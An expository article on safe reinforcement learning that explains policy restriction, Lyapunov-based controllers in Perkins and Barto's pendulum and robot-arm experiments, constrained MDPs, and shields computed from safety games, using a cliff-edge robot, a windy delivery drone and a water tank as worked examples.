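# Making a learning agent safe by restricting its policies in advance

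## Policies, safety objectives and the idea of restriction

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error how to act. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the *reward*, that scores the result. Over many rounds it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. The method has produced strong players of backgammon and Go, and engineers have applied it to elevators, helicopters, robots and cars. A program can lose thousands of games of backgammon while learning without harming anyone, but a single crash can destroy a helicopter.

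Safe reinforcement learning is the field that deals with this problem. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning to maximise reward in problems where the system must also perform reasonably, or respect safety constraints, while it learns, after it has learnt, or both. In one approach, the designer removes in advance every behaviour that could break a stated safety requirement, and the agent learns only among the rest.

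The usual model of a learning problem is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the rewards. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probabilities of its actions if it acts partly at random. The *policy space*, Π, is the set of all policies the agent could end up with. An ordinary learning algorithm searches Π for the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At first the agent has no information about which actions lead to high rewards, so it has to try them, which is called *exploration*. In a simple version, ε-greedy, the agent usually takes the action it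 currently estimates to be best, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one.

A *safety objective* is a stated requirement that a policy either meets or fails. One of the simplest is "remain in T", which a policy meets if a system that starts in a set T of safe states never leaves it. This formulation appears in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002), an early work on agents that cannot learn an unsafe policy. Other objectives add a deadline or allow a small probability of failure. All of them are narrower than the everyday word "safe". For example, a drone whose objective covers collisions with buildings but not birds can hit a bird and still meet the objective.

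*Restriction* means removing policies or actions, before or during learning, so that only those that meet the safety objective remain. Formally, we choose a subset Γ of Π in which every policy meets the objective, then let any learning algorithm search Γ instead of Π.

If every policy in Γ is safe, the designer does not have to prove anything about the learning algorithm, because the agent is always running some policy in Γ, even when it has learnt nothing yet, is exploring, or was given a reward with the wrong sign. Perkins and Barto accordingly assume nothing about the inside of the agent, which may be learning, acting at random or repeating an old policy. If only the best policy in Γ were safe, the designer would have to prove that the algorithm finds it before the agent does any damage, which is hard to prove about a neural network in training.

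### A robot beside a drop

In a simple example, a robot stands in one of three cells in a row, numbered 1, 2 and 3 from left to right. There is a drop to the left of cell 1 and a wall to the right of cell 3. In each cell the robot can go left, stay or go right, though going right in cell 3 leaves it where it is. The safety objective is that the robot never goes over the drop. A deterministic policy picks one of the three actions in each cell, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 deterministic policies.

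On a dry floor, the only action that directly causes harm is moving left in cell 1. Forbidding it leaves two actions in cell 1 and three in each of the other cells, so 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 policies remain. None of them can take the robot over the edge, whichever cell it starts in. The actions that the agent may still take in a state are the *admissible actions* of that state. Policies that choose actions at random are also allowed, provided they give every forbidden action a probability of zero.

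If the floor is icy, a left move carries the robot two cells, while staying and moving right work as before. A left move from cell 3 ends in cell 1, where the robot can still stay or turn back, but a left move from cell 2 takes it over the edge. The restriction must therefore also forbid moving left in cell 2, which leaves 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 policies.

Halfway through its slide from cell 2, the robot is in cell 1 and still moving. It has not fallen, but it can no longer stop. A check of only the next state would have allowed the action that brought it here. An action is therefore safe only if a safe action remains in every state to which it may lead. The *safe region* is the set of states from which some choice of actions can keep the system safe from then on, and the admissible actions are those that are sure to keep the system inside it. The safe region includes a robot at rest in cell 1 but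 not one sliding through it, so the model has to count motion as part of the state.

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) derive their basic guarantee from this definition by induction. A system that starts in the safe region has at least one admissible action, that action leads only to states in the region, and each of those states again has at least one admissible action.

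An objective of never falling forbids moving left in cell 2 even if the agent slides only once in a thousand times. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rule this strict may block most of an agent's actions, which is one reason some designers tolerate a small risk instead.

The guarantee also depends on an accurate description of the floor. Of the 18 policies that are safe on a dry floor, six go left in cell 2, which on ice takes the robot over the edge. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) similarly note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a shield, a component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions, cannot protect against a hazard that the model leaves out.

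### What a ban removes

Suppose the robot always starts in cell 3, on the dry floor. It falls only if it goes left in cells 3, 2 and 1, and exactly one of the 27 policies does this. The other 26 are harmless from this start. Banning left in cell 1 leaves only 18 policies, so the ban removes eight harmless ones as well as the one that makes the robot fall.

Losing these eight policies doesn't limit the agent's behaviour. Each would go left in cell 1 but never reaches it, so it behaves exactly like one of the 18 that differs from it only in the action chosen there. Heck and colleagues restate an older theorem to the same effect. If the objective tolerates no risk and the shield forbids exactly the unsafe actions, the shield makes every policy safe and never blocks an agent that was already meeting the objective.

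The loss becomes real when the designer forbids more than necessary. Suppose she cannot tell whether the floor is icy and forbids moving left in cell 2 as a precaution. If the floor turns out to be dry and the charging point is in cell 1, a robot that starts in cell 3 can never reach it, however much it learns. Some loss of this kind is hard to avoid. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish safe actions from the smaller set that a designer can verify as safe, and admit only the verified ones, so their method may reject a safe action but never accepts an unsafe one. Perkins and Barto concede that their restrictions may rule out satisfactory behaviour that would have scored better, but they think the assurance is worth that loss.

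### Whole policies or single actions

A designer could keep all 26 harmless policies by restricting whole policies, removing only the one that goes left in every cell. Lists of admissible actions for each cell cannot do this. Each of the three left moves occurs in some harmless policy, so keeping all 26 would mean allowing left in every cell, which would also allow the harmful policy.

But the set of 26 policies may not keep the robot safe if the agent learns in the middle of a run. Suppose the agent begins with a policy that goes left in cells 3 and 2 and stays in cell 1. When it reaches cell 1, it updates on what it has seen and switches to a policy that stays in cell 3 and goes left in cell 1. Both policies are among the 26, but the robot falls because the second policy was safe only from cell 3 and the agent switched to it in cell 1. So if the agent may change policy at any moment, every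 policy in Γ has to be safe from every state the agent could be in when it changes. Fixed lists of admissible actions already ensure this, since each admissible step keeps the robot in the safe region no matter which policy it came from.

Listing the allowed actions in each state is also more practical than listing the allowed policies. With a hundred cells instead of three, the robot would have 3¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, which is too many to go through one by one. A hundred short lists of actions are manageable, and an algorithm that picks an action at each step can pick it from the list for the current state. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield in this way, as a map from each state to the set of actions allowed there. If the agent's choice is in the set, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it takes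 an allowed action, such as the one it rates highest.

Heck and colleagues study shields that use the whole history of a run as well as the present state. Even these shields cannot accept or reject each policy separately, because a shield that allows two policies must also allow any mixture of them in which each possible course of events could have come from one policy or the other. Some requirements therefore apply only to whole policies, and no shield can enforce them without blocking some acceptable policies.

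### Penalties, and the two families of safe learning

The more familiar way to discourage an action is a *penalty*, a negative reward for unsafe behaviour. If the robot receives minus 100 for going over the drop, it will probably learn to keep away from the edge. But all 27 policies are still in its policy space, and if it learns only from its own experience, it has to fall to find out that falling is bad. The danger also continues after it has learnt. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 that has correctly learnt to stay in cell 1 still picks left there at random one time in thirty, and over a hundred decisions in that cell the chance of at least one such pick is about 97 per cent. A restricted agent also explores, but it makes its random picks from the admissible actions. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) likewise concludes that methods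 that write a safety property into the reward reduce the risk after training, but must also restrict exploration to be safe during training.

García and Fernández sort the methods of safe reinforcement learning into two families. In the first, the designer changes what the agent optimises. The agent might maximise its worst-case return, its expected return minus some multiple of the variance, or its expected return subject to a constraint. In the second, the agent still maximises expected return, but the designer changes how it explores, using either outside knowledge (initial information about the task, demonstrations or a teacher's advice) or a measure of risk that guides its choices. *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer, 2023) still uses this division when it discusses safety.

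Restriction fits partly under changing what the agent optimises and partly under changing how it explores. García and Fernández depict it as a set Γ of allowable policies inside the policy space Π, and classify it under what the agent optimises, as the "constrained criterion". They grant that it could equally go under exploration, since the agent maximises the same quantity as before, only over Γ. A small Γ does not by itself make an agent safe. Several methods in this group turn the constraint back into a term of the objective, much like a penalty, and García and Fernández object that the group as a whole does not prevent fatal consequences in the short term.

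The choice of constraint also matters. In one grid world, the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and nothing for entering an error state, which ends the run. A policy that heads for the error state as fast as possible has no higher variance of return than one that heads for the goal, so a designer who defined Γ by a limit on variance could allow both policies.

Forbidding actions before the first step, based on what the designer already knows, is closer to the exploration family. One kind of teacher's advice in the survey is a set of actions the agent must choose from, which is in effect a list of admissible actions. García and Fernández also argue that in a high-risk environment no agent can avoid bad states completely without some outside knowledge, because an agent that explores at random must visit a bad state before it can label it as bad.

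## A pendulum and a robot arm that cannot learn an unsafe policy

Perkins and Barto took their outside knowledge from control engineering, where engineers prove, before switching a machine on, that it will settle where they want it. Their agent chooses among a few ready-made controllers rather than choosing forces directly. Each controller is a fixed rule that turns the machine's current state into a torque, and the agent can switch controllers every second. The designer builds the controllers so that every possible sequence of switches meets the safety objective. The switching policies therefore form a safe set Γ, which any learning algorithm can search.

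A designer could list the admissible actions for each of the robot's three cells beside the drop, but she can't do this for every state of a pendulum, because its angle and speed vary continuously. Perkins and Barto instead design actions that are admissible in every state, and use a Lyapunov function to prove that they are. They had already worked on this idea in *Lyapunov-Constrained Action Sets for Reinforcement Learning* (2001). In *Heuristic Search in Infinite State Spaces Guided by Lyapunov Analysis* (2001), they used the same kind of analysis to guarantee that search algorithms find a solution among infinitely many states.

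### Lyapunov functions

A *Lyapunov function* assigns a number to each state of a system, and the number falls as the system moves towards its target. The mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov developed the idea in the late nineteenth century to prove that systems are stable. The number is often a kind of energy. For example, a ball rolling across a flat floor loses energy to friction, so it must eventually stop, even if we can't predict where. In a system with a motor, some actions lower the number and others raise it, so the designer can allow only the actions that lower it.

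Let T be the set of target states and L a function that is positive everywhere outside T. The only condition of Perkins and Barto's main theorem is that, for some fixed Δ > 0, every possible outcome of every action the agent can take outside T either puts the system in T or lowers L by at least Δ. A system that starts in state s then enters T within L(s)/Δ steps, rounded up to a whole number.

To prove this, let k be that whole number and suppose that the system has taken k steps without entering T. Each step lowered L by at least Δ, so L is now at most L(s) − kΔ. Since k is at least L(s)/Δ, this is zero or less. But L is positive outside T, so the system must have entered T within k steps. For example, if L(s) = 2 and Δ = 0.3, then L(s)/Δ is about 6.7 and k = 7. Seven steps outside T would bring L down to 2 − 2.1 = −0.1 or lower, which is impossible.

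L has to fall by at least a fixed amount at each step. If it could go from 1 to ½ to ¼ and so on, it would keep falling forever and the system might never reach T. Since L only falls on the way to T, the system never enters a state with a higher L than the one it started in, which limits how far it can stray.

When random disturbances act on the system, there may be no action that is certain to lower L. Perkins and Barto prove a weaker theorem for this case. It requires that L have an upper limit U and that the agent have a probability of at least q of picking a helpful action at every step outside T. An action is helpful if, with probability at least p, it enters T or lowers L by Δ. The system then enters T eventually with probability 1, and the probability that it is still outside after k steps shrinks exponentially as k grows. This holds because U/Δ falls in a row, rounded up, are always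 enough to reach T, and such a streak eventually occurs.

The system may take a long time to reach T, though. With U = 2, Δ = 0.3, p = 1 and q = 0.1, it needs at most seven falls in a row, which by the theorem have a probability of at least 0.1⁷, or one in ten million. This bound alone allows an even chance that the system is still outside T after almost 50 million steps.

Perkins and Barto define five properties that a designer might want to prove hold either for certain or with probability 1. One is the objective "remain in T". The others are reaching T from any starting state, reaching T and then remaining in it, returning to T infinitely often, and converging to T, so that the system's distance from T shrinks to zero. Reaching T usually means that the agent gets its job done, and much of what the experiments measured was of this kind. No general procedure can decide these properties for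 every system with infinitely many states, so the designer has to build a system for which she can prove them.

### Swinging up a pendulum

In the simulated task, a pendulum hangs at rest from a pivot with a motor, and the agent has to swing it up and balance it upright as quickly as possible. Let θ be the pendulum's angle from upright, θ̇ its angular velocity and u the motor's torque. In units where length, mass and gravity all equal 1, the pendulum's angular acceleration is sin θ + u. The motor's torque is at most 0.225, while gravity exerts a torque of 1 on the pendulum when it is horizontal, so the motor can't lift the pendulum directly and has to rock it back and forth, adding energy with each swing.

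The pendulum's mechanical energy is

E = 1 + cos θ + ½θ̇².

The energy E is 0 when the pendulum hangs at rest and 2 when it stands upright at rest. Its rate of change is −θ̇ sin θ plus θ̇ times the angular acceleration. Since the acceleration is sin θ + u, the gravity terms cancel and leave θ̇u. The energy therefore rises when the motor pushes in the direction the pendulum is moving, falls when it pushes the other way, and stays constant when the motor is off. With no torque, a pendulum with an energy of exactly 2 swings up and comes ever closer to standing upright. Perkins and Barto could therefore take the states with E = 2 as the target set T, and L = 2 − E as the Lyapunov function.

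If a controller always pushes at full strength in the direction of motion, the pendulum can get stuck where the torque balances gravity, such as about 13 degrees from straight down. Perkins and Barto's controller halves its torque near these points. They prove that running it for one second raises the pendulum's energy by at least a fixed amount, whatever state the pendulum starts in. Their agent can only switch between a full-strength and a half-strength version of this controller. It therefore meets the condition of the main theorem and always gets the pendulum to E = 2 within a bounded time.

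They then ran four experiments, giving the agent less prior knowledge each time. The *energy-raising agent* had only the two energy-raising controllers. The *mixed agent* had these and two controllers that applied constant full torque, one in each direction. The *constant-torque agent* had only the two constant-torque controllers. For all three, the motor cut out when the energy reached 2, and the pendulum coasted up. The *balancing agent* had no cut-out and had to bring the pendulum upright itself. It had the two constant-torque controllers and a standard controller that can hold the pendulum up once it is nearly upright. Perkins and Barto added this controller because the task had proved extremely difficult with constant torques alone.

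Each experiment consisted of 25 runs of 20,000 learning trials, in which the agent chose its action at random one time in ten. Each learning trial was followed by a test trial without learning or random choices. Perkins and Barto stopped any trial that lasted 900 seconds. The table gives their results, including the average time to reach the upright position.

| Agent | First ten test trials that reached the goal | First ten learning trials | Last 1,000 learning trials | Last 1,000 test trials |
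|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-raising | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.2 s | 21.0 s |
| Mixed | 96.0% | 35.8 s | 21.0 s | 19.8 s |
| Constant-torque | 82.4% | 62.1 s | 21.4 s | 19.5 s |
| Balancing | 50.4% | 317 s | 22.3 s | 18.7 s |

The energy-raising agent reached the goal in every learning and test trial, taking at most 35.2 seconds. Each of the other agents ran out of time in some test trials.

The mixed agent had the same two good controllers as the energy-raising agent, but it could also choose constant torques instead. If it kept choosing the same one, the pendulum repeated a cycle that never reached an energy of 2. In learning trials, its random choices broke such loops, and it always reached the goal, as the weaker theorem predicts for trials without a time limit. (Perkins and Barto put q at 0.1 here. Only half of the random choices are sure to raise the energy, so 0.05 is safer, but the theorem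 holds for any q above zero.) In test trials it made no random choices, and some of them failed. To make the agent reliable, the designer therefore had to remove the other controllers as well as add good ones.

### What the restriction cost

After training, the energy-raising agent, which was the most restricted, was the slowest in test trials. It needed 21.0 seconds, about 12 per cent more than the balancing agent's 18.7. The main reason is that the energy grows at the rate θ̇u, so the motor adds little while the pendulum is moving slowly, as it does near the end of each swing. Pushing against the motion at that point loses a little energy but saves time overall, because the pendulum turns round sooner and spends more of its time moving fast enough to gain energy quickly. The energy-raising agent could not do this. The best it could do was switch to half strength, which delayed the turn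 less than full strength did.

The cut-out accounts for some of the rest. The balancing agent could keep accelerating the pendulum towards the top and then brake, while the other three had to let it coast. The constant-torque agent, which had the cut-out but no restriction on energy, took 19.5 seconds. This suggests that the cut-out caused about a third of the 2.3-second gap, though the balancing agent also had an extra controller.

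The restriction barely slowed the agent while it was still exploring. In the last 1,000 learning trials, the energy-raising agent averaged 21.2 seconds, about the same as the mixed agent and faster than the other two. A random choice between two energy-raising controllers does little harm, whereas a constant torque at the wrong moment can undo part of a swing. The restriction would therefore have little effect on the speed of an agent that has to keep exploring while it works. All four agents also ended up faster than the full-strength energy-raising controller alone, which took 24.83 seconds.

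Two years earlier, Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto (2000), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, had tried to reduce the drawbacks of the restriction by loosening it. In their strictest design, every action had to lower L. In a looser one, the agent could never raise L, and at each step a controller proven to lower L took over with a fixed probability. In the loosest, the agent could do anything between these takeovers. All three designs reach the target with probability 1. The loosest performed much worse than the others at first but best after training, when it beat the proven controller alone by about 6 per cent. However, its agent can raise L, so the design does not guarantee that the system stays in any particular region on the way to the target.

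In a version of the task where the pendulum received random jolts, the restriction did not visibly worsen long-term performance. The agent had to keep the pendulum within about 30 degrees of upright for as much of 999 seconds as possible. Perkins and Barto gave one agent three controllers that all steer the pendulum back to this zone and differ only inside it. Another agent could choose only full torque in either direction or none. In the first test trial, the pendulum spent 468 seconds outside the zone with the three controllers and 922 with the simple torques. Over the last hundred test trials, the averages were 193 and 203 seconds, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

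Both agents had the same very weak formal guarantee. The jolts have no maximum size, so the pendulum returns to the zone infinitely often with probability 1 under any controller, including one that does nothing. The better start therefore came from well-designed controllers rather than a stronger guarantee.

### The robot arm

Perkins and Barto next simulated an arm with three joints, whose state consists of three angles and three angular velocities. Starting from each of nine positions, the agent had to bring the arm to rest stretched out horizontally. The penalty for a trial grew with the arm's distance from the goal and with any torque beyond that needed to hold the arm still at the goal.

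Engineers usually control such an arm by *feedback linearization*. They calculate torques that cancel both gravity and the forces that the moving joints exert on one another. The arm then behaves like a simple linear system, for which standard methods supply a controller and a Lyapunov function. The method is reliable, but it wastes torque cancelling motion that could have helped.

Perkins and Barto designed five controllers in this way: a basic one, a faster one, a gentler one, and two that fold the arm so that it takes less torque to swing. Only the basic controller was guaranteed to lower L from every state, so they put a check on each of the other four. Each of these runs only while L is not yet small and is falling fast enough. Otherwise, the basic controller takes over. The check works much like a shield inside each action and lets the agent switch freely among all five controllers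 without ever raising L. For comparison, a second agent had the same five controllers without the checks.

Each of the 25 runs consisted of 1,000 rounds, with a learning trial and a test trial from each starting position. In the test trials of the first ten rounds, the average cost was 445 for the restricted agent and 2,219 for the unrestricted agent, the latter with a margin of error of 1,900 either way. In the last hundred rounds, the unrestricted agent had the lower average, at 284 against 320. The restriction thus raised the final cost by about 13 per cent, close to the increase in the pendulum task. With exploration switched on, the restricted agent still had the lower cost at the end, at 353 against 442.

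The worst cases differed far more. The highest cost of a test trial was 2,412 for the restricted agent and 244,510 for the unrestricted agent, about a hundred times as much. The restricted agent's longest test trial took 10.9 seconds, while the unrestricted agent failed to reach the goal in some trials before the cut-off at 250 steps. When Perkins and Barto added random disturbances to the joints, the main theorem no longer applied, though the weaker one still guaranteed reaching the goal with probability 1. The results barely changed. In the last hundred rounds, the average test-trial cost was 327 for the restricted agent and 308 for the unrestricted agent, and the highest costs were 2,488 and 244,580.

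Even the unrestricted agent relied heavily on engineering knowledge. In pilot experiments, agents with simple torque actions found it virtually impossible to bring the arm to the goal. The comparison therefore measures how forcing L to fall affects agents that already have good controllers.

### What the guarantees depend on

In the first three pendulum experiments, the energy never exceeded 2. Perkins and Barto note that this can serve as a safety constraint, since a pendulum with too much energy might damage its equipment or swing dangerously fast. However, the limit came from the cut-out, which was part of how they defined the goal, and not from restricting the actions. Without the cut-out, the energy-raising controllers would increase the energy without end. With it, the limit applied equally to the constant-torque agent and the energy-raising agent. The balancing agent had no cut-out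 and no guaranteed limit. Perkins and Barto also capped the pendulum's speed in their simulation, because some of the worst-behaved agents learnt to drive it towards infinity.

In the pendulum task, the choice of actions ensured that the agent finished the job, while the pendulum never swung too fast because of how the goal was defined. In the arm task without disturbances, the choice of actions ensured both completion and safety. Since L never rose above its starting value, the arm could not leave the region of positions and speeds where L was at or below that value.

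These guarantees hold for the simulated equations, which for the pendulum include no friction. Suppose the pivot of a real pendulum had a friction torque equal to a tenth of the angular velocity. With an energy near 2, the pendulum passes its lowest point at a speed of about 2, so friction resists with a torque of about 0.2. The half-strength controller applies a torque of 0.1125, so during a second spent around that point the pendulum would lose energy, L would rise and the condition of the main theorem would fail. With the full-strength controller, which applies 0.225, the pendulum would still gain a little energy. The arm's guarantees also depend on its equations, because its controllers calculate the forces that they cancel.

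The simulation did not quite match the theory. It advanced in steps of a hundredth of a second, so the energy usually overshot 2 by about 0.0001 before the motor cut out. Perkins and Barto added a corrective torque to remove the excess.

Perkins and Barto point out that if the designer knows the equations exactly, as in their examples, the agent can learn in a simulator, where accidents do no harm. It then doesn't need the restriction to stay safe while learning, though the restriction would still be useful as a proof that the finished policy is safe. But learning on the real machine matters most when the designer doesn't know exactly which machine the agent will face. Perkins and Barto conjecture that their approach would still work if the designer could find one Lyapunov function valid for a whole class of machines, so that the agent could safely tune itself to the one it faces. They left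 this for future work.

### From certain descent to expected cost

The hardest part of the method is finding L. Perkins and colleagues admit that they have no general procedure for arbitrary nonlinear systems, though engineers know suitable functions for many practical ones. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) criticises earlier methods for relying on hand-crafted functions and proposes a way to compute such functions. It also changes the safety objective. In its *constrained Markov decision process*, each state has a safety cost as well as the usual rewards, and a policy is safe if its expected total safety cost is at most a limit d₀.

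Their test problem is a grid of 25 by 25 cells in which a robot must reach a destination. Each obstacle hit counts as 1, and the average total per run must not exceed d₀. In one setting d₀ is 5, so a policy meets the constraint if it hits five obstacles on every run, or if it hits none in nine runs out of ten and fifty in the tenth.

L now works like a budget. L(x) is the expected safety cost the agent is allowed from state x onwards, and the budget at the start may not exceed d₀. In each state, the agent must choose its action probabilities so that the cost of the present state plus the expected budget at the next state is no more than the present budget. For example, if the budget is 2 and the robot has just hit an obstacle, at a cost of 1, the expected budget at the next state must be at most 1. A policy that follows this rule everywhere has an expected total cost of at most d₀. The rule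 still restricts the agent's choices in each state, but it limits only the expected cost, so a single run can go far over the budget.

To compute L, Chow and colleagues start from a policy already known to be safe and divide its unused budget among the steps. If this policy hits one obstacle per run on average, takes 40 steps, and the limit is 5 hits, the four spare hits give the agent an allowance of 4/40 = 0.1 hits per step. The agent finds a better policy within this allowance, computes a new L from it and repeats. Chow and colleagues prove that if the model is known and the first policy is safe, every later policy is safe too.

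In tests on the grid with a known model, their policy-iteration method stayed within the limit at every density of obstacles and still performed well. Methods that replace the total budget with stricter surrogate limits also produced safe policies, but these were hardly better than the cautious starting policy. In a further test, the agent did not know the model and used neural networks to estimate the costs, so the proof holds only to the extent that the estimates are accurate. Chow and colleagues also started these agents from a randomised policy. They report that the policies stayed safe once the algorithm had found a safe one, so the agents could break the limit before then. A follow-up for continuous actions, *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019), claims only "near-constraint" satisfaction.

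Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, name Perkins and Barto's work as the earliest to combine Lyapunov functions with reinforcement learning. They also cover control barrier functions, a related tool for keeping a system inside a safe set. Many of the later methods they describe learn the Lyapunov function from data, and several no longer forbid actions that raise it. Some add a Lyapunov term to the reward, and others add one to the loss, the quantity that a neural network minimises in training. *LC-SAC* (2026) also builds the stability condition into the loss. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) still restricts the agent to actions that keep L decreasing, although L is now learned.

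## A delivery drone in a grid: computing the safe actions from a model

Perkins and Barto had to find a Lyapunov function by hand before their agents could start learning. If a system has finitely many states, a computer can find the safe actions without one. The designer writes a safety objective and a model of the system, and an algorithm computes which actions in each state can keep the system safe whatever happens next. A shield then restricts the agent to these actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought this method to reinforcement learning from earlier work on control software. Könighofer and colleagues (2025) explain it with the example of a drone that delivers packages among buildings on a windy day.

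### The objective and the model

Alshiekh and colleagues write objectives in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about how a system behaves over time. For the drone, the objective could be

G ¬collision.

The symbol G means "at every step from now on" and ¬ means "not", so the formula requires that the drone never collide with anything.

The language can also express rules about the order of events. In Alshiekh and colleagues' main example, an agent controls the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot water tank. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. A shield must track when the valve last moved to enforce this last rule. The algorithm therefore translates the formula into an *automaton*, a simple machine that changes state as events occur and enters an error state when they violate the formula.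 It then combines the automaton with the model of the tank, which reduces the whole objective to never entering certain states.

The model only has to include what matters for safety. For the tank, it includes that between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and that between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. The agent's task is to save energy, and the heater's energy consumption depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows in advance. The model leaves out energy consumption because it can't make the tank overflow. For the drone, Könighofer and colleagues suggest leaving out the temperature and the destination. A model reduced this way can be small enough to compute a shield from, even when the full problem is far too large to solve by the same methods.

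The model can be imprecise, but it has to allow for everything the real system can do. The model above covers a tank whose inflow is always 1.5 litres a second, but not one whose inflow sometimes reaches 3. Alshiekh and colleagues don't guarantee safety in the second case. Their algorithm counts any run that departs from the model as a win for the agent, so the shield blocks nothing from that point on.

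### The wind as an opponent

To get an absolute guarantee, Könighofer and colleagues drop the MDP's probabilities and turn it into a two-player *safety game*, with the environment as the agent's opponent. The agent chooses an action, the environment chooses one of its possible results, and the agent wins if the system never enters an unsafe state. Rare gusts count as much as common ones, but the designer only needs to know which results are possible, not how likely they are.

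A small version of their drone example shows how to solve such a game. The grid has columns 1 to 5 from west to east and rows A to D from south to north. A building fills cells 5A, 5B and 5C. The wind comes from the southwest and is so strong that the drone can only fly north or east. Whichever it chooses, it moves one cell in that direction or, in a gust, one cell to the northeast. Once it reaches row D, it is clear of the building.

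The algorithm works backwards from the crash. It keeps a set of bad cells, which at first contains only 5A, 5B and 5C. In each round, it adds every cell from which the wind can push the drone into a bad cell no matter which action the drone takes.

In the first round, it adds 4A and 4B. From 4A, flying north can end in 5B and flying east can end in 5A. From 4B, flying north can end in 5C and flying east can end in 5B. It does not add 4C, because flying north from there leads to 4D or 5D, which are both clear.

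In the second round, the algorithm adds 3A, because flying north from there can end in 4B and flying east ends in 4A or 4B, both of which are now in the set. In the third round, it finds nothing to add and stops. The nearest candidate is 2A, but flying north from there leads to 2B or 3B, and neither is in the set.

The cells it added are called *dangerous*. A drone in 3A is two cells away from the building, but the wind can already force a crash by carrying it to 4B and from there into the building. The cells outside the set make up the safe region, which game theorists call the *winning region*. The table shows the admissible actions in each cell (N for north, E for east), which are those sure to keep the drone in this region.

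| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | clear | clear | clear | clear | clear |
| C | N, E | N, E | N, E | N | building |
| B | N, E | N, E | N | dangerous | building |
| A | N, E | N | dangerous | dangerous | building |

The same calculation for the water tank involves a game with 602 states, and Alshiekh and colleagues computed the shield in less than a second. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. An open valve must stay open for three seconds and can let in 6 litres in that time, so a tank holding 94 litres could fill up. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because a tank holding 3 litres could run dry if the valve were closed for three seconds.

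### Why the shield forbids nothing that is safe in the model

The shield forbids an action only if it could take the drone to an unsafe or dangerous cell, as flying east from 2A could take it to 3A. By construction, the wind can force a crash from any such cell however well the drone flies, so allowing the action would mean giving up the guarantee. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, call this kind of shield *most permissive* because it allows the largest set of actions in every state.

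Alshiekh and colleagues prove the same point with probabilities. They construct an MDP that fits the designer's model and gives every result the model allows a probability above zero. In this MDP, a forbidden action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent does afterwards. The designer can't rule out that this MDP is the real one.

But if gusts never occur in row A, the ban on flying east from 2A is as needless as the robot's ban on moving left in cell 2 when the floor is dry. Treating the environment as an opponent can also leave no safe action, for example if other aircraft may behave in any way. The designer then has to accept a weaker guarantee, such as a low probability of collision.

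### What the experiments found

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in five simulated tasks. In two of them, a robot had to visit coloured regions of a grid in a fixed order while avoiding the walls. On a 9 by 9 grid, it was also not allowed to stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row, and computing the shield took 2 seconds. On a 15 by 9 grid, it also had to avoid another robot that circled the centre, and computing the shield took 0.6 seconds.

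Only the unshielded agents ever had a negative total reward in an episode, and the shielded agents tended to learn faster. On the smaller grid, one unshielded agent, which received an especially large penalty for unsafe actions, never reached the maximum reward, but the other unshielded agent and the shielded agent did.

On the larger grid, only one agent found the best path. It ranked three actions at each step, the shield let through the first safe one, and the agent received no penalty for rejected actions. Shielded agents that proposed only one action at a time, or that received penalties for rejected actions, settled on worse paths. All the shielded agents were equally safe, so how a designer connects a shield to the learning algorithm can affect performance without affecting safety.

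In the third task, a car learnt to drive clockwise around a block in an area 480 pixels across. The shield received only which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall, but this was enough to prevent every crash. The car also learnt faster with the shield. Without it, the car was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank task, all the agents found an optimal policy, but those with a shield found it much sooner.

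The last task was the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which the agent steers a submarine that rescues divers. The submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, and was not allowed to surface with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board. The shield prevented all violations but didn't change how well the agent played. The agent's only input was the screen, whereas the shield got the depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers from the simulator. On a real submarine, the shield would depend on sensors that can fail.

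In Könighofer and colleagues' demonstration, two drones fly in a grid with buildings. The agent flies the first drone and has to deliver a package. It receives a reward for arriving, a penalty for a collision and a small penalty for each step. The model assumes that the second drone is trying to collide with the first, so the guarantee holds however the second one flies. Over five runs, the shielded agent never had a collision, during training or afterwards. The unshielded agent eventually learnt to avoid collisions and earned about the same reward, but it took many times as long because it had to learn to avoid the second drone, which is the hard part of the task.

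Faster learning is common in these experiments but not guaranteed. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a restrictive shield can slow learning, because visiting unsafe states can help an agent understand its task.

### Why learning still converges

Some learning algorithms come with a proof that, in any MDP, they eventually find an optimal policy. The proof still applies when the agent has a shield, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP, with the same rewards but fewer actions in some states. Such an algorithm therefore eventually finds an optimal policy for this new MDP, which is the best policy that the shield allows.

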